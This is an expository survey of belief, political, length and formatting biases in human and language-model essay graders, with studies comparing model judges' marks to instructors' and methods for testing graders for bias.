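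An argument's validity affected people's judgments much more when the conclusion was unbelievable. In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations. According to the selective scrutiny account, people accept a conclusion they believe and check the logic only if they don't believe it. According to the misinterpreted necessity account, they misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow from the premises. For example, they may think they can go by their beliefs as long as the premises don't rule the conclusion out.

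A later challenge came from signal detection theory. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* explains that the theory separates sensitivity, which is how well someone tells strong arguments from weak ones, from the criterion, which is how strong an argument must seem before they accept it. Suppose valid arguments seem one standard deviation stronger to a student than invalid ones. With a neutral criterion, she accepts 69% of the valid arguments and 31% of the invalid ones, a gap of 38 points. If she lowers her criterion by 1.5 standard deviations for conclusions she likes, she accepts 98% of the valid arguments and 84% of the invalid ones, and the gap shrinks to 14 points. The smaller gap makes her seem to reason worse about those conclusions, although her sensitivity hasn't changed.

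Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, explain that Dube, Rotello and Heit used this model in 2010 to question every existing account of belief bias. Dube and colleagues argued that people are just more willing to say yes to believable conclusions. The 1983 results don't fit the simplest version of that claim, because the average acceptance rates in the experiment with 64 students imply a sensitivity of about 0.67 for believable conclusions and 1.43 for unbelievable ones. But such estimates depend on the model's assumptions, so researchers turned to data on how confident people were in each answer.

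If an instructor adds a point to every essay she agrees with, she still ranks those essays correctly, and a colleague could subtract the point. But if she stops checking the arguments in them, she gives good and bad essays similar marks, and adjusting the marks afterwards can't fix that.

### From syllogisms to real disputes

People also favour their own side when they judge ordinary arguments. In an experiment described in *Respect and political disagreement*, participants rated arguments about whether security agencies should be allowed to use messages from social networks. As a group, they rated the arguments for and against about equally strong, but individual ratings depended on the rater's own position. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, a meta-analysis of 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants, found that people rate otherwise identical information more favourably when it supports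 their politics. The average effect was a correlation of about 0.25, or roughly half a standard deviation, and was nearly the same for liberals and conservatives.

Teachers may do better when they mark. Paul Musgrave and Mark Rom (2015) had teaching assistants at several institutions mark anonymous political science essays, and found much weaker evidence of partisan bias than critics of universities had claimed. *(Why) Liberal Faculty Don't Discriminate Against Conservative Students in Grading* (2019) discusses a study of more than 7,200 American undergraduates, in which liberal students had higher grades than conservative ones with similar backgrounds and SAT scores, but by less than 0.1 on a four-point scale. That study didn't compare essays, so the gap could have causes other than bias, and many of the grades must have come from courses where politics never came up.

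None of this work had philosophers mark philosophy essays. The closest evidence is the case where Cooper and colleagues' raters agreed on the strength of a critique but disagreed about its conclusion. Philosophers practise separating an argument from its conclusion, so they may be less biased than most people, but their own belief that they are is weak evidence. *Bias in bias recognition* reports that people see the influence of prior beliefs more readily in others than in themselves. Choosing open-minded graders won't solve the problem either, because people who score high on open-mindedness favour their own side about as much as everyone else, according to *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*.

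### Belief bias in language models

The best language models of 2025 had almost no belief bias on syllogisms. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments and compared each model's accuracy when logic and belief agreed with its accuracy when the two conflicted. The table shows five of them.

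| Model | Accuracy when logic and belief agree | Accuracy when they conflict | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% | +1.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | +7.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | +31.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | +46.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 |

The large differences are probably not belief bias. Poddar and colleagues included arguments about made-up things such as "blargs" and counted their conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 arguments in the "agree" group were invalid, and 58 of the 78 in the "conflict" group were valid. A model that rejected every argument would get 78% of the first group right and 26% of the second, which would look like a belief bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of the valid arguments. At that rate of acceptance, it would have scored about +43 even if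 the subject matter had no effect on its answers. Gemma, by contrast, accepted too many arguments.

Results on other tasks are more mixed. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a belief when new evidence goes against it, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. The bias was close to zero in a Qwen model that reasoned at length before answering. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports no detectable confirmation effect in Claude Opus 5, but a 42-percentage-point effect in GPT-5.6 Sol, so an instructor can't assume a recent model is free of the problem.

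Earlier models did worse on syllogisms. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites studies from 2024 in which models favoured plausible conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises. Small models still have this bias. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) found this bias in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and got better results by having the model translate each syllogism into logical notation for a theorem prover to check.

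A model that can check a syllogism may still miss bad reasoning in an essay. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a "fallacy-oversight bias", in which a model judge checks only whether the conclusion is correct and overlooks faults such as circular reasoning. In philosophy, nobody has the correct conclusions to check against, so the judge would in effect mark the essay against its own opinion.

### Moral and political slant

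*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions that divide people, such as whether to paralyse one patient to save four others from paralysis. The models often called a question debatable when they had that option, but they were much more likely to favour a side when they had to judge two short texts, one for each side, even though the instructions allowed a tie. A model's neutral answers in conversation are therefore poor evidence that it will mark neutrally.

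A model that prefers one text isn't necessarily biased, because that text may contain the better argument. Radharapu and colleagues limited the texts to 100 words and varied their order, but a model wrote them, and it may have argued one side better. The same doubt applies to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), in which model judges chose the same side in 78% to 86% of repeated trials of the same scenario. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) gives clearer evidence of a problem. In one of its studies, only the instructions surrounding the arguments changed, but many models still varied widely in how much stronger they rated one side than the other.

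Judges can also share a slant. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had three models score the political leaning of a left-wing, a right-wing and a balanced text. On average, they gave the left-wing text 50, the right-wing text −62 and the balanced text 15.5, which is somewhat to the left. The judges agreed closely in the main experiment, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91. However, the test used only one text of each kind, so the balanced text may really have leaned left.

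A model may also change its mark depending on who seems to have written the argument. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports a test in which six systems gave 2,976 ratings to short policy arguments attributed to different organizations. GPT-6 Sol gave an argument about national security 0.64 out of 1 under the name College Republicans, but 0.36 under that of the anti-war group CODEPINK. It gave a civil-rights argument 0.72 and 0.74 under the same two names, so it didn't simply mark CODEPINK down. Loi's explanation is that it penalized arguments that seemed out of character for their source. Anonymous marking would hide the name, but not a sentence such as "as a Catholic, I believe". This bias may be worse in human graders, since *Label Over Logic?* (2026) finds that source labels affect people's judgements of fallacies more than models'.

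### When an absurd conclusion counts against the argument

Philosophers have a good reason not to ignore an argument's conclusion completely. Poddar and colleagues give this valid argument: all mammals walk, whales are mammals, therefore whales walk. Anyone who knows that whales don't walk should infer that a premise is false. Philosophers use the same reasoning when they reject a moral principle because it would allow a surgeon to kill one healthy patient and give that patient's organs to five others.

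Probability theory supports them. If an argument is valid, its conclusion is true whenever all its premises are true, so

P(all premises are true) ≤ P(conclusion is true)

Suppose a grader thinks that each of two independent premises is 90% likely. The chance that both are true is 81%, so the conclusion must be at least 81% likely. If she is confident that the conclusion is only 10% likely, she can't keep all these opinions. She may reasonably decide that a premise is much less plausible than it looked. A rubric that asks for plausible premises, such as Harrell's, would then seem to allow a lower mark.

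One reply is that this affects only the mark for the premises, because the grader's opinion of the conclusion is irrelevant to whether it follows from them. Another is that philosophers disagree about what is absurd. Some accept the conclusion about the surgeon, so if each grader used her own certainty as evidence, the student's mark would depend on who graded the essay.

The grader can avoid much of this by treating the absurdity as an objection. A student who defends a principle that would permit the surgeon's killing should notice this and answer it, perhaps by explaining why the killing would have worse consequences overall, and the grader then marks that answer. A student who rejects the principle has to answer its defenders' best objection, such as why five deaths are better than one. One essay may still be harder to write than the other. If only one position has a well-known counterexample,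 the student defending that position has more to do in the same number of words and may deserve a lower mark.

Loi similarly wants judgements about the source kept separate from judgements about the argument. Who is speaking can be good evidence when we have to take a claim on trust, but it is much weaker evidence when we can inspect the argument ourselves. An instructor could write "I think this conclusion is false" in the comments and then explain which premise or step lost the student marks.

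### Safeguards and a test with reversed conclusions

Specific criteria may help keep the grader's opinion of the conclusion out of the mark. Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* describes an experiment in which teachers marked identical writing samples that seemed to come from a Black or a white child. Their judgements differed by 4.7 percentage points on a general scale, but the gap nearly disappeared when they used a rubric with specific criteria. The experiment tested bias about the writer's race, so the result may not apply to opinions about the conclusion.

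A grader can also write down the premises before marking the argument. In the 1983 experiments, students who didn't mention the premises judged almost entirely by belief, though this doesn't prove that requiring them to mention the premises would have helped. A model judge can go further and replace the subject matter with letters. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that rewriting syllogisms in abstract form substantially reduced the influence of their content. This works only for judging validity, since nobody can say whether "all A are B" is plausible. For political texts, *Poli-Bias* (2026) hid the names of countries and had a second model from another developer repeat the scoring, and neither step changed the results much.

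A department can test a grader for the bias by giving her matched essays with opposite conclusions. The following pair is invented and much shorter than real essays.

> The dead cannot be wronged. To wrong someone is to make their life go worse, and nothing we do can make a life go worse once it is over. Some will say that a secret betrayal wrongs a friend who never learns of it, but the friend, unlike the dead, could have learned of it.

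> We can wrong the dead. Breaking a promise wrongs the person we made it to, and we can break a promise to someone who has died. A secret betrayal wrongs a friend even if the friend could never find out, which counts against the objection that we cannot wrong people who could never know.

Each essay has a valid argument, an undefended controversial premise, one objection and a reply about the same example. The department also makes a weaker version of each by deleting the last sentence, which leaves the objection unanswered. It mixes the four texts into ordinary marking over several weeks. A model judge should see each text in a separate conversation. Suppose an instructor who believes that the dead cannot be wronged gives these marks out of 10.

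| | With the reply | Without the reply | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dead cannot be wronged | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| The dead can be wronged | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The last column is more informative than the one-point gap between the complete essays, which may exist only because the first essay is slightly better. When the reply was missing, the instructor took off one point if she agreed with the conclusion and three if she didn't, as the selective scrutiny account would predict. If she had just added a point to essays she agreed with, both would have lost the same amount.

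The second essay may still have needed its reply more than the first did. To check, the department gives the same texts to an instructor who thinks that the dead can be wronged. If he takes three points off the first essay and one off the second, the graders' opinions probably caused the difference. If he also takes one point off the first and three off the second, the difference probably comes from the texts.

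One set of texts is not enough to judge a grader. If the gap between paired marks has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across topics, the average over 20 topics has a standard error of 1.5 / √20, or about 0.34, which is small enough to detect a one-point bias. The topics should include some where the grader favours the positive answer and some where she favours the negative one. Marking one pair 100 times with a model judge costs almost nothing, but it would only average out the model's inconsistency, and any difference in quality between the two essays would remain.

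## How closely language-model judges match instructors' marks

A model judge can mark essays very differently from an instructor even if it isn't biased for or against their conclusions. Researchers measure the difference by giving the model essays that people have already marked and comparing the two sets of marks. Nearly all the essays in the comparisons below come from psychology, biology, law or school writing classes, so the results apply to philosophy only by analogy.

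The only philosophy essay among them comes from a 2025 test by journalists at the French broadcaster France 3. They had ChatGPT write the essay for the philosophy baccalauréat, then asked a teacher and several AI graders to mark it. The teacher gave it 8 out of 20, and the AI graders gave it 15 or more. That is a large gap, but human examiners have differed by as much as 12 points on the same philosophy script. The result may not hold for students' work, since ChatGPT wrote the essay.

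### A test on 761 psychology essays

The fullest recent comparison is *AI in University Assessment* (May 2026), from OpRaise, a project led by the Cambridge psychologist Deborah Talmi. The project collected 761 psychology essays from 125 students at three English universities, all of which had been marked in the ordinary way between 2022 and 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash then marked the same essays. Their developers have since released stronger models.

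OpRaise tested 27 prompts per model, combining three options for each of three features. The prompt included no rubric, only the grade boundaries, or the full rubric. It also left out the usual distribution of marks, included it, or included it with a warning about the model's tendency to avoid extreme marks. The model then gave an overall mark straight away, marked each criterion first, or chose a grade band before an exact mark. OpRaise picked the best prompt for each model using 153 of the essays and then applied it to all 761, so the results may slightly overstate the models' performance.

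British universities mark out of 100 and group the marks into bands: a first (70 or more), an upper second (60 to 69), a lower second (50 to 59), a third (40 to 49) and a fail. The table compares the examiners' marks with an average of the three models' marks, weighted towards the more accurate models.

| University | Essays | Same band | Average difference in marks | Quadratic weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
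|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

OpRaise describes the Cambridge kappa as close to what two human markers would reach, but the band agreement as too low for any use in marking. At Manchester Metropolitan, the average error is nearly the width of a band.

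The models were much more consistent than they were accurate. When they re-marked 100 essays over five days, Gemini gave the same mark 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. They also agreed with one another more closely than with the examiners, with a kappa above 0.74 for every pair of models. Agreement among the three models may therefore not confirm that a mark is right, since they could have similar marking biases.

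One such habit may be favoring certain kinds of prose. The models gave somewhat higher marks to essays that were longer, had a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences, or used more linking words. The examiners' marks were almost unrelated to these features. This is only a correlation, and experiments that change only the wording are needed to show that it caused the higher marks.

### Why a narrow spread of marks raises band agreement

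The 63% for Cambridge is hard to interpret without knowing how varied the essays were. Suppose a judge gives every essay an upper second without reading it. The numbers below are invented and assume 100 essays at each university.

| | First | Upper second | Lower second | Third | Fail | Judge's band agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University with a narrow spread | 15 | 75 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
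| University with a wide spread | 20 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 35% |

The judge agrees with instructors more than twice as often at the first university as at the second, although it uses no information about the essays at either. Kappa is zero at both, because chance alone would produce the same agreement. If 60% of the Cambridge essays had received upper seconds, a band agreement of 63% would be only slightly better than giving every essay an upper second.

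The University of Cambridge's summary of the project, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, reports that the researchers suspect this kind of effect. Marks varied least at Cambridge, where students wrote all the essays in exam halls, and most at Manchester Metropolitan, where all the essays were coursework. Nottingham had a mixture of exam essays and coursework.

But the spread can't be the whole explanation, since kappa was also highest at Cambridge. If a judge's errors stay the same size, a narrower spread should lower kappa, because the real differences between essays become smaller relative to the errors. The average error was 5.2 marks at both Cambridge and Nottingham, yet kappa was 0.61 at Cambridge and 0.42 at Nottingham, so the models seem to have ranked the Cambridge essays more accurately. Perhaps the Cambridge examiners were more consistent, or differences in quality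 are easier to see in essays that students write without help in an exam hall. A department can't tell from another university's results how well a model would mark its own students' essays.

### Central tendency bias

All three models gave marks closer to the middle than the examiners did. On average, they gave several points less to an essay the examiners had marked at 75, and several points more to one marked at 50. They agreed most closely with the examiners on marks in the upper 50s and low 60s. OpRaise also compared the spread of marks, using a score on which 1 would mean that a model's marks varied as much as the examiners'. The scores ranged from 0.47 for Gemini on the Cambridge essays to 0.82 for Claude on the Nottingham essays.

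Some of this would happen even with a perfect judge. An essay that gets 75 from an examiner is more likely to have been lucky than unlucky, so its true mark is probably a little lower. If the average is 62 and the examiners' reliability is 0.5, the expected true mark is

62 + 0.5 × (75 − 62) = 68.5

A perfect judge would therefore give essays marked at 75 an average of 6.5 points less than the examiner did, and essays marked at 50 six points more. Its marks would have √0.5, or 71%, of the examiners' spread. If the examiners' reliability is instead 0.8, which is possible because the universities moderate their marks, a perfect judge would keep 89% of the spread. All the models' marks are less spread out than that, so the models would be causing at least some of the compression. A second instructor's marks would help to settle this. If she also gave the essays marked at 75 several points less,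 the models' lower marks would not be evidence of bias.

When a language-model judge can't distinguish a brilliant essay from one that is just unusual, a mark near the average also keeps the expected error small. Choosing the prompt with the smallest errors can therefore favour prompts that produce such marks, and a brilliant essay then gets an upper second instead of a first.

In a smaller study, *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (August 2026), Kay, Rutherford and colleagues had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 first-year biology essays of about 1,500 words on seven criteria. They chose essays with a wide range of marks. According to their statistical model, an essay that the human marker had given 50 would get about 66 from ChatGPT, and one given 80 would get about 67. Human error can't explain these results. Kay and colleagues say that the models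 could broadly recognize better and weaker essays, but a student couldn't judge from a one-mark difference whether her essay was any good.

ChatGPT's average marks were closer to the human average than its marks for individual essays were to the human marks. The human average was 66.1, and the model averages ranged from 3.6 points below it to 7.3 above, depending on the version and the prompt. For individual essays, the differences ranged from −24 to +21 points. Only one person had marked each essay, so some of the large differences may be due to human error. The versions tested, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, were out of date by the time the study appeared.

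The same compression appears in school writing. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) tested six GPT and Llama models on 3,352 essays by American school students and 1,917 by Korean learners of English. On the American essays, two human raters agreed with a kappa of 0.72, while no model got above 0.30 with either rater. On the learners' essays, the best model reached 0.34. Newer models were not consistently better than older ones, but the newest GPT model tested was GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025.

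Mathew and colleagues found that, in the essays with the largest disagreements, the models were too generous to short, thin essays that answered the question and too strict with well-developed essays with spelling and grammar mistakes. This makes the bias toward long essays in the psychology study seem less universal. In the school essays, the human raters rewarded length, probably because the longer essays developed their ideas further.

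### Older tests and a misleading measure of error

Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025) found even weaker agreement with instructors in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*. They gave five models 67 project essays from an Italian master's course in psychology. Students had proposed ways to improve people's well-being, and instructors marked the proposals for coherence, originality, feasibility and relevance. Kappa was between −0.04 and 0.02 for every model, which is no better than chance.

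The course was a hard test for the models because nearly all the students did well. The human marks averaged 26.3 out of 30, with a standard deviation of only 2.2. The course kept no record of who gave which mark, so how far the instructors agreed with each other is unknown. The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, are also several generations old.

The study still shows that a low average error can be misleading. One model, DeepSeek v2, was off by only 1.7 points out of 30 on average, but its marks had no correlation with the instructors', and giving every essay the average mark would produce roughly the same error. A seller of grading software could therefore truthfully advertise an average error under 6% even if the product can't tell a good essay from a bad one.

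*Can AI grade your essays?* (Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported more encouraging results. It compared five models with 37 teachers on 20 stories by German pupils in Years 7 and 8. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between its overall marks and the teachers' average, though it marked too generously. That average combined three to seven ratings per story, which makes it easier to match than a single teacher's mark. The sample was also small, and it consisted of stories rather than arguments.

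In a 2024 study by Lundgren, now mainly of historical interest, GPT-4's marks for political science essays were close to the human marks on average, but agreement on individual essays was low (kappa = 0.18).

### Law exams and the value of a model answer

The best results come from law. In *GradeLegal*, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on two German law assignments, which graders mark from 0 to 18. One was a public law practice exam with 16 scripts, about a city's ban on feeding pigeons. The other was a take-home criminal law assignment with 71 scripts, each about four times as long. The models received different amounts of information. The table gives quadratic weighted kappa for GPT-5, the best model, and its successor GPT-5.1.

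| Information in the prompt | GPT-5, public law | GPT-5, criminal law | GPT-5.1, public law | GPT-5.1, criminal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal instructions | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Detailed instructions and rubric | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Detailed instructions and sample solution | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Detailed instructions, rubric and sample solution | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

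With full information, GPT-5 agreed with the public-law instructor as well as human assistants did when they used the same rubric. But there were only 16 scripts, and GPT-5 was the best of 27 models on them, so some of its success may be luck. GPT-5.1 did worse when it had more information. A later model, GPT-5.2, recovered to 0.87 in public law and 0.43 in criminal law. A department that has tested one version therefore can't assume that the next will mark as well.

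Differences between the two assignments could explain the gap between 0.91 and 0.60. The criminal-law question was more open, its answers were longer, and a legal expert other than the instructor wrote its rubric. A philosophy essay on a topic of the student's choice is even more open and can't have a sample solution.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) compared marks from a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, with those of human reviewers on 45 solutions to German law cases. Three reviewers marked each solution without knowing who or what had written it. Their highest and lowest marks for a solution differed by 23.9 points on average, on a 100-point scale. The model's marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of the three reviewers' marks, and its pass/fail decisions had a kappa of 0.60 with theirs.

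The model's correlation of 0.76 with the average of the three reviewers' marks is about what we would expect from a fourth reviewer. The average had a reliability of 0.84, which implies about 0.64 for a single reviewer by the Spearman–Brown formula. A fourth reviewer's marks should then correlate with the average at about √(0.64 × 0.84), or 0.73. A perfect judge could reach √0.84, or 0.92.

People wrote 30 of the 45 solutions, some with help from AI, and language models wrote the other 15. The correlation was 0.76 for the human-written solutions and 0.64 for the model-written ones. Nagl and colleagues also formally tested whether a judge could replace one of the reviewers. Two of the six models passed the test on the human-written solutions, though there were too few reviewers to be sure, and all six did worse on the model-written solutions. This difference is another reason not to draw conclusions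 about student essays from the France 3 test.

The table puts the best results side by side, with the newest first. The statistics differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Texts | Best agreement with human marks | Human agreement on the same texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | 50 biology essays | Almost flat: about 66 for a 50, about 67 for an 80 | Not measured |
| OpRaise | 761 psychology essays | Kappa 0.33 to 0.61 | Not measured |
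| Al Zubaer and colleagues | 16 public-law scripts | Kappa 0.91 | Kappa 0.91 |
| Al Zubaer and colleagues | 71 criminal-law scripts | Kappa 0.60 | Not measured |
| Nagl and colleagues | 45 law case solutions | Correlation 0.76 | About 0.73, estimated |
| Mathew and colleagues | 3,352 American school essays | Kappa 0.30 | Kappa 0.72 |
| Gaggioli and colleagues | 67 psychology projects | Kappa 0.02 | Not measured |
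| Seßler and colleagues | 20 school stories | Rank correlation 0.74 | – |

### Panels of judges

Combining marks from several models may compensate for the unreliability of any one. Al Zubaer and colleagues tested this with two panels of three downloadable models, one of large models and one of smaller ones, taking either the median or the lowest mark. With the rubric and the sample solution, the large models' median reached a kappa of 0.88 in public law, compared with 0.79 for the best of the three alone. In criminal law, the panel raised kappa only from 0.45 to 0.47. For the smaller models, taking the lowest mark worked better and raised kappa in criminal law from 0.34 to 0.49.

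Taking the lowest mark is a crude correction for generosity, and it would make marks too low if one of the models were too strict. The panels also didn't help when the models had only minimal instructions. Combining marks doesn't remove a bias that all the models share, so in the psychology study the combined marks were still too close to the middle.

Members of a panel can also agree with each other because the panel has left out a reasonable opinion. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three Thai bar examiners and 26 models mark the same 15 answers, five to each of three questions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows any number of graders. On two of the questions, they compared agreement among the examiners with agreement among a panel of three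 leading models, and both groups had an alpha of 0.75.

The examiners disagreed about three answers to the third question, in which the candidate reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the section of the law that decides the case. The official marking rules don't cover this. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 gave marks in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and three gave marks between the lenient and strict ranges. Only the small GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner's marks, and it didn't match them consistently.

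Over all 15 answers, alpha was 0.77 for the three leading models and 0.36 for the examiners. The models appear far more reliable only because they nearly all took the same side. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that researchers who choose the model that agrees best with a group of people will tend to choose one that shares the majority's view. There were only three examiners, and a different three might have had the opposite majority view.

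Philosophy instructors could easily split in the same way over a student who reaches a sensible conclusion but never defends her main premise. If a department used a panel of models that all graded such work leniently, its marks would become more consistent, but the strict view would no longer affect them, even though no one had argued against it.

### What improves agreement

The best evidence is for giving the model a full rubric. In the German law study, a full rubric helped most models, and usually more than a sample solution did. Al Zubaer and colleagues also cite a study by Cope and colleagues, in which GPT-5 marked 205 scripts from four American law exams. Its marks correlated with the professors' at up to 0.80 without guidance and up to 0.93 with a detailed rubric. But GPT-5.1 got worse with a rubric, and Kucia and colleagues found that a full rubric slightly lowered a Llama model's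 agreement on separate criteria. The law rubrics list the points a good answer should make, which is much more specific guidance than a criterion such as "answers the strongest objection".

Sample scripts seem to help models less than they helped the Dutch raters in the experiment by Bouwer and colleagues. When Mathew and colleagues added two essays with their human marks to the prompt, agreement improved modestly for some models and not for others. Kay and colleagues showed ChatGPT human marks, with or without the marker's comments, and also found small and inconsistent gains. When they gave ChatGPT the rubric and then one essay after another in the same conversation, its average mark was about seven points too high and its marks were the most compressed of all, so an instructor should probably start a new conversation for each essay.

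It is less clear that telling a model the expected distribution of marks helps. OpRaise tried this along with an explicit warning about the bias, but even with the best prompts the marks were too close to the middle. It reports results only for those prompts, so we can't tell how much the distribution contributed.

A department could instead stretch the marks afterwards. Suppose a model's marks and the instructors' marks both average 62, but the instructors' marks vary twice as much. Doubling each of the model's marks' distance from 62 turns a 66 into a 70 and a 58 into a 54. When two sets of marks have the same average and spread, quadratic weighted kappa equals their correlation. For one set of the American school essays, the best model had a kappa of 0.30 but a correlation of 0.57 with the first rater, so adjusting the average and spread of its marks could nearly double its kappa. That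 would still be below the 0.72 between the human raters, because stretching doesn't change the ranking. With a rank correlation of 0.36, as at Manchester Metropolitan, stretching would mostly move wrong marks further from the average.

OpRaise's advisers wanted people to keep the final say over marks, and suggested using models to find marks that need a second look. A department would re-read the essays on which the model and the instructor differ most. The model wouldn't need to be as good as an instructor, but central tendency bias would distort the selection. The largest differences would tend to be on the best and worst essays, even where the instructor was right. An instructor's average mark for an essay that deserved a first might also go unnoticed, because the model gave it an average mark too. Comparing how the model and the instructor rank the essays, instead of their marks, would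 remove the first problem but not the second.

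## Testing a model judge for bias toward length, fluency and confident tone

The models in the OpRaise study gave higher marks to longer essays with more complex sentences. To test whether such features cause the higher marks, a researcher changes one surface feature of a text, keeps the argument the same, and has the judge mark both versions. The difference between the two marks shows how much that feature affects the judge's marking.

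### Essay scorers before language models

Essay-scoring software had this problem long before chatbots. Programs such as e-rater, which the testing organization ETS began using in 1999, predicted a human grader's mark from measurable features like vocabulary and grammar errors. ETS researchers later invited writing experts to try to fool e-rater. One expert wrote a few paragraphs and repeated them 37 times, and e-rater gave the essay a high mark.

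Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, became the best-known critic of essay-scoring programs. In 2014 he and a group of students built the Babel generator, which takes up to three keywords and produces a grammatical essay that makes no sense. A commercial scorer gave a Babel essay on privacy 5.4 out of 6.

Perelman had also criticized human graders. After the SAT added an essay in 2005, he found that the length of the published sample essays predicted their marks about 90% of the time. But a student with more to say will usually write more in 25 minutes, so the graders weren't necessarily rewarding length itself.

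### One paragraph in three versions

Here is an invented paragraph in a plain version.

> Misleading someone with a true statement is probably as bad as lying. In both cases the speaker wants the listener to believe something false. Some will say that a misled listener is partly to blame for jumping to a conclusion. But that seems a poor excuse if the speaker chose the words to lead her there.

The padded version is almost twice as long but adds no reasons.

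> This paragraph is about the relationship between misleading someone and lying to them. Misleading someone with a true statement, as opposed to a false one, is probably as bad as lying. In both of these cases, the case of misleading and the case of lying, the speaker wants the listener to believe something false. At this point it is necessary to turn to an objection. Some will say that a misled listener is partly to blame for jumping to a conclusion. Having set out this objection, I will now reply to it. That seems a poor excuse if the speaker chose the words to lead her there.

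The overconfident version replaces "probably" with "unquestionably" and "seems" with "is clearly".

> Misleading someone with a true statement is unquestionably as bad as lying. In both cases the speaker wants the listener to believe something false. Some will say that a misled listener is partly to blame for jumping to a conclusion. But that is clearly a poor excuse if the speaker chose the words to lead her there.

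Suppose a model judge marks each version ten times, in separate conversations, and its marks out of 10 average 6.0 for the plain version, 6.8 for the padded one and 6.5 for the overconfident one. Padding raised the mark by 0.8 and confidence raised it by 0.5. But the changes may also affect what the paragraph deserves, so

bias = change in the judge's mark − change the text deserves

Instructors can estimate the second term by marking the versions without knowing which came first. They might take 0.2 points off the padded version for being tedious, and 0.5 off the overconfident one because one short reply doesn't put the conclusion beyond question. The judge's bias is then 0.8 − (−0.2) = 1.0 for padding and 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0 for confidence. A judge that gave the overconfident version 6.0 would seem unaffected by tone, but it would still have a bias of 0.5 because it didn't deduct points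 for the overstatement.

A real test needs many paragraphs, and it is hard to pad them without changing their claims. When Chen and colleagues had a model pad scientific claims, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. In 67% of 46 pairs, most of the human annotators thought that one version claimed more than the other. Filtering out such phrases cut this to 11%. The annotators still disagreed about whether a more precise description changes the claim, so Chen and colleagues left the padded sentences out of their results.

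### Longer, tidier and more fluent versions

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had five model judges compare pairs of answers with the same content. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other. In other pairs, one answer had markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and the other was plain prose. The judges could declare a tie. The table gives the share of pairs in which a judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other answer, so an unbiased judge would score zero.

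| Judge | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The formatting bias is larger for every model except Llama. Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every model except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. Students rarely hand in philosophy essays with bullet points, so this bias matters more when models judge text written by other models.

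The effect of padding also depends on the kind. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had 15 models compare answers to factual questions, some terse and others with extra clauses that sounded authoritative but added no information. GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated answer in every pair with equal content. But obvious filler made an answer less likely to be chosen, so the padded paragraph about lying might lose marks, and a student would gain more from padding that looks like substance.

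Xu, Zeng and colleagues added a term for elaboration to the Bradley–Terry model. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, its coefficient was 1.78, which means that the more elaborate of two equally good answers would win about 86% of the time. With GPT-5.1, the coefficient was only 0.14, for a win rate of 53%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly preferred terse answers. Stronger judges generally had less of this bias. That may not hold for philosophy essays, because even a strong judge can't check most of their premises the way it can check a factual statement.

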